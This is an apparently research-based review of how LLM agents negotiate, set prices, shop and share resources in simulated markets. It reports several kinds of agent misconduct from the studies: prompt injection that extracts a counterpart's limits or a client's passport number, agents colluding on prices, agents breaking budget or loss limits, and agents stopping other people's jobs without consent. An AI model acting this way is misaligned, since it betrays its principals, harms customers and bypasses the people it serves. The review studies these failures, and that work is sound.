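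How much the delay matters depends on how long a round takes in practice. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, in which case the 66% figure is far too pessimistic, but a round might take a day if a manager has to approve each offer. The ranking of the models also depends on the length of a round. The flagships took more rounds than the weakest models (3.25 against 2.75) but found better contracts, capturing 98.9% of the surplus before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. Qwen3-Max was the slowest of all, and its share fell from 98.7% to 50.8% after accounting for delay.

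### One negotiation in numbers

In an invented negotiation that uses the study's prices, demand is high and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore the average demand, 80 units. The shop can expect to sell about 76 of them, because demand sometimes falls short and the shop can never sell more than it has. The expected revenue is $4,561, and subtracting the $2,400 it costs to make the units leaves a surplus of $2,161.

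The supplier opens with 60 units for $2,700. The shop refuses and proposes 80 units for $3,200. The supplier counters with 80 units for $3,500, which the shop accepts in round three. The last row of the table shows this deal, and the other rows show what might have happened instead.

| Contract | Agreed in | Supplier's profit | Shop's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units for $2,700 | Round 1 | $900 | $895 | $1,795 |
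| 80 units for $3,500 | Round 1 | $1,100 | $1,061 | $2,161 |
| 80 units for $3,800 | Round 1 | $1,400 | $761 | $2,161 |
| 80 units for $3,500 | Round 3 | $891 | $859 | $1,750 |

Going from 60 units to 80 creates $366 of value. Raising the payment from $3,500 to $3,800 only transfers $300 from the shop to the supplier. Waiting until round three multiplies both profits by 0.81, which reduces their total by $411, more than the better contract added. Both sides would have done slightly better if the shop had accepted the first offer. Without this reduction for delay, both would have gained from haggling.

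A shop with low demand would lose $305 if it accepted the same opening offer, because it would sell only about 40 of the 60 units and take in $2,395. The agents had instructions never to accept a loss, but GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss for one side 36% of the time, and those of another older model, Qwen2.5-14B, 20% of the time. The three flagships never accepted a loss when they negotiated with copies of themselves. Shops accepted losses more often than suppliers, probably because a supplier only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a shop has to estimate its sales. Software that calculates the profit before an agent can accept a deal would catch most of these errors.

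### How the agents split the surplus

In theory, the more patient side should get most of the surplus, because it loses less by waiting. When the supplier was much more patient, the shop's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the shops' agents got 40%. When the shop was much more patient, its equilibrium share was 91%, but the agents got 71%. With all nine models, the split was closer to even than the equilibrium.

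The split also depended on who made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the shop's average share was 70% for Alibaba's models, 50% for Google's and 40% for OpenAI's. Alibaba's figure was high partly because its models were weak sellers. As a supplier, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus against the other two companies' flagships. In Anthropic's Project Deal, stronger models got better prices, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds the same among OpenAI's models: GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned only $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how much it would get. A buyer of negotiating software would have to test the particular pairing of models, and retest it after each update.

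An LLM agent's patience is a number in its prompt, the discount factor, and its owner can enter a false one. This is the simplest form of strategic delegation, and it can work in this experiment because the other agent sees the number. When the supplier's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more for the supplier if the prompt said 0.9. When a shop's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better if the prompt understated the shop's patience, perhaps because this made them settle sooner. The researchers changed only one side's number at a time, so they did not test what happens when both owners enter false ones.

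### A competition between prompts

The agents in the supply-chain study had nearly identical instructions and ran on different models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead ran a competition in which every agent used GPT-4o-mini and entrants from more than 50 countries wrote the prompts. Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, where they could test their own prompts against each other. The organisers then ran the prompts on a sale the entrants had not seen, of a used table, and gave them feedback and five days to prepare a final version.

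In the final, every agent met every other agent in three negotiations, over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The chair sale was only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the total value they created, how satisfied the other side was and how quickly they finished. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations and 253 entrants. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants for the version published in 2026.

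A separate model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each agent's prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points on average and created more value. But when there was a deal, warm agents got less out of it than cold ones, and dominant agents got more.

These results are compatible because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a warm agent closes nine deals out of ten and gains $10 from each, while a cold agent closes six and gains $13 from each. The warm agent makes $90 and the cold one $78. A seller with another buyer waiting loses less when a deal fails, so a tougher agent may suit them better.

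The link between warmth and deals may not be entirely causal, because the entrants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is also a 2024 model, and it did worst on loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study. The satisfaction scores came from the agents, but they correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings given by people who negotiated with the agents.

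Some of the most successful tactics would not work on people. One agent used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. It got its counterparts to reveal what they were willing to offer, then objected whenever they proposed anything worse. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction, which lowered its overall score. The agent that earned the most points over several issues used a more ordinary method. It was prompted to work out its priorities, its walk-away point and the other side's likely interests before it began, and to keep those notes hidden. It ranked second in the competition for the other side's satisfaction.

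### Consumer purchases

*The Automated but Risky Game*, from June 2025, tests agents that negotiate purchases for buyers and sellers. Its dataset lists 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes with their actual retail prices, and the researchers used 50 of them in the experiments. Both agents see the retail price, but only the seller's agent sees the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o estimated. The buyer's agent has a budget and is told to get the lowest price it can. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, each played both roles against every model, including themselves. The researchers tested five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, at which the right outcome is no sale.

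The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discounts obtained by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. If real markets work the same way, a shop has more to gain from a better agent than its customers do. A seller's total profit also depended on how many deals it closed. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and volume, and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

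Some agents made deals that their principals would have rejected. Buyers' agents spent more than their budgets, and some paid more than the retail price, which a customer could have paid without negotiating. Sellers' agents sold below cost. Other pairs kept bargaining without reaching an agreement. Larger budgets also made buyers' agents give in sooner, even though they were still instructed to get the lowest price. Agents with small budgets got much bigger discounts on the same products. A customer might therefore do better by telling the agent a lower limit than the real one, but could then lose a purchase worth making.

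All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably break a stated budget less often, because the flagship models in the supply-chain study almost never accepted a loss. It is less clear that they have stopped conceding early when the budget is large, because doing so involves neither an arithmetic error nor a broken rule.

The study also cannot measure whether a purchase was a good one. It scores the buyer's agent by the discount, and there was no real customer who would use the car or house. A real customer might gladly pay $300 more for a car with a boot the right size, or might decide halfway through the negotiation that they don't need a car.

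### What an agent must keep private

A human agent has legal duties to the principal, and closing a deal does not fulfil them. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned five of these duties into a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The agent must reject terms worse than the principal's limit (loyalty), ask before exceeding its authority (obedience), keep secrets (confidentiality), make no false claims (candour) and pursue available remedies (diligence). The secrets include personal facts such as a diagnosis or passport number, weaknesses such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative, and the principal's limit, which is the most tempting to reveal.

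In one test, an agent sought a credit from an internet provider, which offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would escalate the complaint if she got less than $145. The provider settled at exactly $145, so the agent respected its client's limit but got her nothing above it.

Liu could measure the effect of such slips because the counterparty is a fixed program that always responds to the same words in the same way. A simple scripted agent that never revealed its limit captured 70% of the surplus that a faithful agent could get. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none. For two LLM agents, a similar sentence reduced the surplus captured by about 30 percentage points in cases where they reached a deal both with and without it. These are worst-case figures, because the program exploits every disclosed limit and today's LLM counterparties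 often don't.

The test has 252 situations, each with seven versions of the counterparty's tactics. Liu ran most of them on 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) released in 2025 and 2026. A result counts as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome and breaches none of the first three duties.

| Model | Faithful success | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
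| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% |

Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. Prompt injection was the counterparty's most effective tactic on average. In one case, a fake compliance notice got Gemma-4-12B to send its client's passport number and home address. The models complied with injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, so smaller models still have the weakness that one entrant exploited in GPT-4o-mini.

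Attempts to prevent these breaches had little success on the one model Liu tried, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A software check on agreements stopped nearly all the unauthorised ones, but it did not read messages and so did not prevent disclosures. Another set of instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, and switched off or set low the extended reasoning of models that have it. In the supply-chain study, models without extended reasoning made most of the loss-making deals, so the models in Liu's study that have it might also do better with it switched on.

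### Training agents to bargain

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trace some of these failures to how developers train assistants. Training rewards a model for being open, agreeable and quick to find consensus. These habits help when the model is talking to its own user, but lead it to reveal too much and give in too early when it negotiates with someone else.

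The researchers tried to train different habits into a small model, Qwen3-4B, using a method they call SocialRL. The model negotiates many times, and after each negotiation it gets a score based only on the result for its principal. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. They used six kinds of negotiation, including two over prices (Craigslist and Marketplace) and one over meeting times (Calendar). The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the six and for all six together.

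| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Calendar | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Average of all six | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

In Marketplace, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus. In the earlier example of a bicycle with a $30 surplus, the untrained model would keep about $5 for the buyer and the trained model about $25. The trained model had learned to start low, with 78% of its opening offers as a buyer below its target price, up from 3% before training. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, did even better without this training, so general progress may make specialised training less important.

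The skills carried over best between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist, for example, raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on job negotiations, which cover five issues such as salary and holiday, brought smaller gains on four of the other five tasks. But training on Calendar cut the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. These figures come from models that were each trained on one kind of negotiation. A single model trained on all six in turn averaged between 0.56 and 0.63, depending on the order. In a further experiment, the model wrote down what the other side wanted and what it would do next. Training on those notes helped more than training on the moves alone.

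In the two price games, the seller loses whatever the buyer's agent gains. A buyer's agent can score 0.99 only because the sellers in the test let it, and much of the advantage may disappear if shops train their agents too. Because the score has no penalty for lying, a company that trained its agents this way could end up with agents that bargain better but are worse on Liu's duty of candour, and it could not tell this from the scores.

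This kind of training also needs a number for every possible result. In Calendar, the agent receives a value for each free slot in its principal's week. Real people rarely know their preferences that precisely, and they change their minds. Liu's simulated principal did raise its demands partway through 30% of the situations, and 13% of the deals that agents made afterwards satisfied only the old limit, even though the principal had announced the new one. Because the researchers supplied the preferences, none of these experiments can measure how often an agent would misunderstand what a person wants. They also cannot measure whether the person would be happy with the deal, and they do not show how much the results depend on who gives the instructions. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that when different people wrote the prompts for the same model,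 the differences between those people carried over into the deals and grew.

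## Competition and collusion in simulated markets

A seller that posts a price for everyone must consider what rival sellers will charge as well as its buyers, whereas a negotiating agent has to satisfy only one counterparty. Researchers study this with pricing games, in which several agents each set a price, a formula determines how much each one sells, and the process repeats for hundreds of rounds.

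### Retaliation without an agreement

Many of these experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers each have a product that costs $1 to make. The products differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers, and customers can also buy nothing. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round, is $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92. The table shows the profits from one round with 100 potential customers.

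| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the price high | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.80 | $33.80 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.00 | $20.20 |
| Price war | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |

The sellers face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Seller A gains $7.20 once by undercutting but loses $11.50 in every round of a price war, so a seller that expects retaliation does not cut its price. Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers can do it without discussing it.

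Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn to collude using only the results of their own pricing. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of estimated future profits, with one estimate for each combination of the two sellers' prices in the last round and a price the program could charge now. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. It then adjusts the estimate for that price towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of its new situation.

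Suppose both programs charge $1.92 and A happens to try $1.66. Its profit jumps, so its estimate for undercutting rises. But B is learning too, and finds that it does better against a low price by lowering its own. Once B reliably does so, A earns little after an undercut, and its estimate for undercutting falls below its estimate for staying at $1.92. In the experiment, prices settled above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

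Other researchers dispute how much of this is collusion. Lee cites two studies which found that similar prices can arise when programs explore too little. A program that stops experimenting before it has properly tested low prices will keep charging a high one. Many other learning methods don't produce high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven of them in all 28 combinations, in a market with identical products. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairings had reached the competitive price.

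Q-learning is also too slow for most shops. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) treated Q-learning programs as fully trained only when their preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than 11 years for those rounds alone.

### LLM agents as sellers

An LLM agent needs no such training, because it already has general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its cost, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and it could not send messages.

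The researchers tried two versions of these instructions, which differed only in a few lines. In the first, they told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 games with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes even above $1.92, and profits were close to the maximum. Yet when the researchers asked, agents with the first version consistently answered that lower prices sell more.

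The agents seem to have kept prices up to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the games to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, just under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

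Fear of retaliation therefore raises prices, but the retaliation was mild. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower with the first version of the instructions and about 0.2 cents lower with the second. Even at the higher rate, a seller that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would provoke a response of less than 3 cents, too little to make the cut a mistake. These are averages, and agents may react more strongly to a large cut, but the figures suggest that the high prices depend partly on a threat that the agents seldom test by cutting their own prices.

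Wording affects agents' behaviour in auctions as well as in shops. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of agents bid against each other in repeated auctions for an item that was worth the same to both. Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when they instead mentioned that higher bids win more often.

The same instructions can affect different models differently. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again led to higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall, and the second version's average was below the competitive level. The problem can persist in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the first version to GPT-5.2, and its average price was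 $1.79.

### A private channel and a public list

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pricing game in which three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10, tried to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Fish and colleagues mention that models also used messages to collude in Vending-Bench, a business simulation run by the company Andon Labs.

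Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. A public list makes tacit collusion easier because every seller can see an undercut at once and match it in the next round.

However, matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard. Anthropic does not report how high the prices were. One of the pilot experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) shows why the level matters. Five LLM sellers could chat with each other, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to improve margins. All five asked the same price every hour in all five sessions, but in four of the sessions they traded at between $86.68 and $90.50, when the competitive price was $90.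 Prices were clearly too high only in the fifth session, at $97.13.

### The number of sellers, patience and information

Two sellers who can see each other's prices and will keep competing indefinitely are unusually well placed to collude. Economists have long argued that collusion gets harder with more sellers, because each gains more by undercutting and it is less clear whom to punish. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents built on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran ten games of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers.

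They measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter the market. Against that benchmark, prices were 11% too high with four sellers and 3% too high with five. Lee puts the competitive price at $1.33 for four sellers, and the same demand formula gives $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The last column of the table below uses these figures.

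| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers settled on $2.00, exactly what a monopolist would charge, perhaps because it is also an obvious round number. Four sellers took longer than two to reach a stable price (542 rounds against 195) but overcharged by about as much. Five sellers never reached a stable price, and the figure for them is the lowest price on offer at the end. So more sellers help customers, but less than the original comparison suggests.

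Agents' patience also affects prices, as the folk theorem suggests. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to care only about immediate profit, prices fell to the competitive $1.47. With one patient and one impatient agent, the average price was $1.62. A vaguer instruction may not lower prices. Fish and colleagues added a line to their second prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at $1.69. The agents even wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

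Announcing the last round would be a tougher test of collusion. In theory, everyone undercuts in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. Agents then have no reason to keep prices high in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lee's agents knew only that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, and Keppo and colleagues changed how much the agents valued the future without giving them an end date. We can therefore infer little from these results about markets with a known end, such as the sale of tickets for a single concert.

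Collusion also requires sellers to notice when a rival cuts its price. Keppo and colleagues found that the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.58 when one of their two agents could not see the other's past prices. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the same change lowered it only from $2.31 to $2.09, which is still above the monopoly price.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In Bichler and colleagues' simulated market, the products are identical and the seller with the lower price gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. LLM agents that set a price every round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices well above that level. In another setup, the agents saw only summaries focused on their own profits, and chose every 25 rounds how often to charge each possible price. When both sellers used this setup, prices moved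 towards the competitive level. It is also cheaper to run because it calls the model less often, so some sellers may adopt it to save money rather than to comply with competition law.

### Different models in one market

Real competitors will often use different models, which might make it harder for them to anticipate each other. Lee tested this in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, each set to its lowest reasoning level. The profit index below is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Each row averages 20 games of 200 rounds, and a market counts as settled if prices hardly changed in the last 50 rounds. The monopoly price is $2.05.

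| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Settled markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Gemini and Claude sellers came closer to the monopoly profit when they shared a market than when either model had a market to itself, while the market with one of each model was close to competitive. The GPT row shows why profits alone can mislead. GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would, but only because they charged so much that many customers bought nothing.

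Lee's results also cast doubt on retaliation as the main explanation for high prices. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. In the first 30 rounds, they often responded when a rival undercut them, and prices came down. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Prices may stay high because the agents stop experimenting. Critics raised much the same objection to the Q-learning results.

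Sellers that keep their prices high are easy for rivals to exploit by undercutting them. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did most to keep the price high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Fish and colleagues found something similar when they gave two sellers different instructions. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A company choosing a pricing model would therefore prefer one that slightly undercuts its rivals over one that keeps the price high. But if all four sellers chose DeepSeek, their profits would be only a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level (third row of the table).

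Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed prices, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger. But when they paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning program, prices never settled, though they remained 2% to 8% above the competitive level. This fits the evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only after both stations adopted pricing software.

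### When buyers use agents too

In most of these games, a formula stands in for the customers, comparing all the prices instantly and responding to every cent of difference. Sellers gain from undercutting each other only because customers notice the lower price. If customers' agents shop differently, sellers may have little reason to cut prices even when they are not colluding.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with invented restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches the listings, asks businesses' agents about their menus and facilities, receives proposals and pays for one. At first it doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. With ideal search results,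 the leading models of the time came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

Suppose two restaurants each spend $8 to make a meal. One charges $14 and replies to customers' agents in one second, while the other charges $12 and replies in three. If the agents accept the first proposal ten times as often as the second, then out of 110 customers, 100 go to the expensive restaurant, and the cheaper one earns $40 from the other ten. Cutting its price to $10 would halve its profit on each meal and would not win over customers whose agents had already accepted the first offer. Replying first at $12 would bring it 100 customers and $400. It should therefore spend its money on faster software instead of lower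 prices, while the faster restaurant can charge more, so customers pay too much even though the restaurants haven't colluded.

Waiting two more seconds would hardly inconvenience these customers, so the marketplace could hold all the proposals and deliver them together. But the order in which an agent reads them might still affect its choice. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that when GPT-4 chose between two film summaries, it picked the first 73% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that position would not favour either text in their main experiment.

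That experiment tested whether models prefer text written by other models. For each of 109 products from a shopping website, a model wrote a new description from a list of features taken from the original. Other models, or sometimes the same one, then saw both descriptions and chose which product to recommend. The researchers repeated this with scientific abstracts and film summaries, and also asked people to choose. The table shows how often each group picked GPT-4's version.

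| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

For products, people mostly preferred the original descriptions to GPT-4's, which suggests that the models did not favour GPT-4's simply because they were better. *Reply to Yu et al.* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions, so the originals were not obviously badly written. The comparison with people is rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap was smaller for text by the weaker GPT-3.5 and disappeared for films.

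Both descriptions were of the same product, so a biased choice did not leave the buyer worse off. The experiment does not show whether a shopping agent would pay $5 more, or accept a worse product, because it liked the description. Even a bias that only affects choices between otherwise equal products would give sellers a reason to have a model write their listings. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using a model for this a "gate tax", which falls on people who would otherwise write their own.

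### Who keeps the savings

Personal assistants could save their users money by avoiding hidden fees, but sellers can respond by changing their prices. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market to find out how much of the saving users would keep. The six sellers advertise a car for about $70 a day, although each rental costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees. They charge up to $15 if the car is returned without enough fuel, which only the renter can prevent, and up to $12 for a pre-selected extra, which an assistant can cancel online.

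LLMs played the sellers, the assistants and 200 renters. After the market had run for a while, half the renters received an assistant. The researchers ran several copies of each market from that point, letting sellers change their prices and terms in some copies but not in others. Comparing the copies separates the direct effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

Assistants that were allowed to cancel the extra saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond, and $8.70 when they could. Sellers responded by raising their daily rate by $4.40 and lowering their fees, which won back about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from making sure that the renter had a car, because renters without an assistant sometimes never finished booking and had to spend $120 on taxis.

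Economic theory suggests that people without an assistant will pay more, because a seller that loses fee income from half its customers has to raise the advertised price for everyone, including those who still pay the fees. A forecast that used the same measured behaviour, but replaced the LLMs with fixed rules, put this added cost at $3.60 a day. In the full simulation it was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94 either way, so it may have been zero. This is probably because sellers that gave up a fee dropped it for all customers. The share of unassisted rentals that included the charge for the extra fell by 30 percentage points, which helped to offset the higher daily rate.

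The result depended heavily on how the sellers behaved. When they relied more on fees, people without assistants paid $5.60 a day more once others had assistants. With a different model in every role, people without assistants paid $4.70 less. In another test, pricing software set the fees, and sellers charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. The saving from having an assistant, measured over the whole run, fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day, mostly because people with assistants paid more than before.

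The simulated renters were also unlike real customers. They read some of the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas in studies of online shoppers, 0.1% to 1% open a licence agreement. Yet without help they cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could only give advice raised this to 93%, and one that could also cancel raised it to 97%. Real people who never read the contract might gain more from advice, or might ignore it. The $3.70 saving is even less certain, since it depends on how often a language model fails to book a car.

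Sellers can also make it harder for an assistant to act. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assistants managed to cancel at most 13% of the time. Few sellers in the main simulation obstructed cancellation, but about half did in the variant where they relied most on fees.

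## Shared resources and group behaviour in simulations

Many agents will represent principals who are not rivals from the start, unlike the sellers in a pricing game. Colleagues' agents may book time on the same computers, patients' agents may phone the same clinic, and friends' agents may put together one food order. The principals want different things, and agents in simulations often fail to find a sensible compromise that would suit most of them.

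### One agent each or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much a group loses when each person has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which several people draw on one limited resource, and compared three arrangements: a coordinator, which is a single agent serving everyone; a talking team, in which each person has an agent and the agents can message each other; and a silent team, in which each person has an agent but the agents cannot send messages. No agent starts with a goal for the group. The scenarios cover four settings, and the researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

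In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share one night's budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to meter their models. In one, four people have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. People tell their agents what is at stake, such as a deadline, and the agents can start, shrink or stop any job, including other people's. The score is the value of the jobs finished by morning, as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, the talking team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

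The task is hard even for the coordinator, which read every request and still missed 36% of the available value. That is about half of what the talking team missed. The rest of the team's shortfall came from dividing the work among separate agents.

Agents can waste a shared token budget by starting too many jobs. Suppose the budget covers two of four equal jobs, and an unfinished job is worth nothing. If all four agents start, the tokens run out with every job half finished and nobody gets anything, whereas two jobs would get done if two agents held back. Across all the runs, the lower scores of larger teams were closely associated with tokens used on unfinished work, late starts and agents that never acted.

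Most agents in teams of sixteen never did anything. The share of agents that did any work fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. In a typical team of sixteen Sonnet agents, one or two did all the work. The larger teams also had different jobs, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank someone else's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, probably because stopping a minor job frees tokens for an important one. The group's score can therefore rise even when one person loses work because a colleague's agent stopped their job.

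In the three scenarios of a smaller test, four programmers each wanted a bug fix included in a software release, but there wasn't enough time to check them all. Talking teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. The coordinators handled the fixes almost exactly in order of importance. When a talking team completed any two fixes, the more important one went first at most 49% of the time, no better than chance.

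### A full clinic and a group order

The clinic scenarios involve 17 to 52 callers, each with an agent. The calendar is full, so to get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the displaced patient. The researchers counted a success only if both patients ended up with an appointment and the urgent patient's was before the deadline. In half of the 24 scenarios, the patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls, some from other people, such as relatives.

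| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: talking team | Facts spread over calls: coordinator | Facts spread over calls: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

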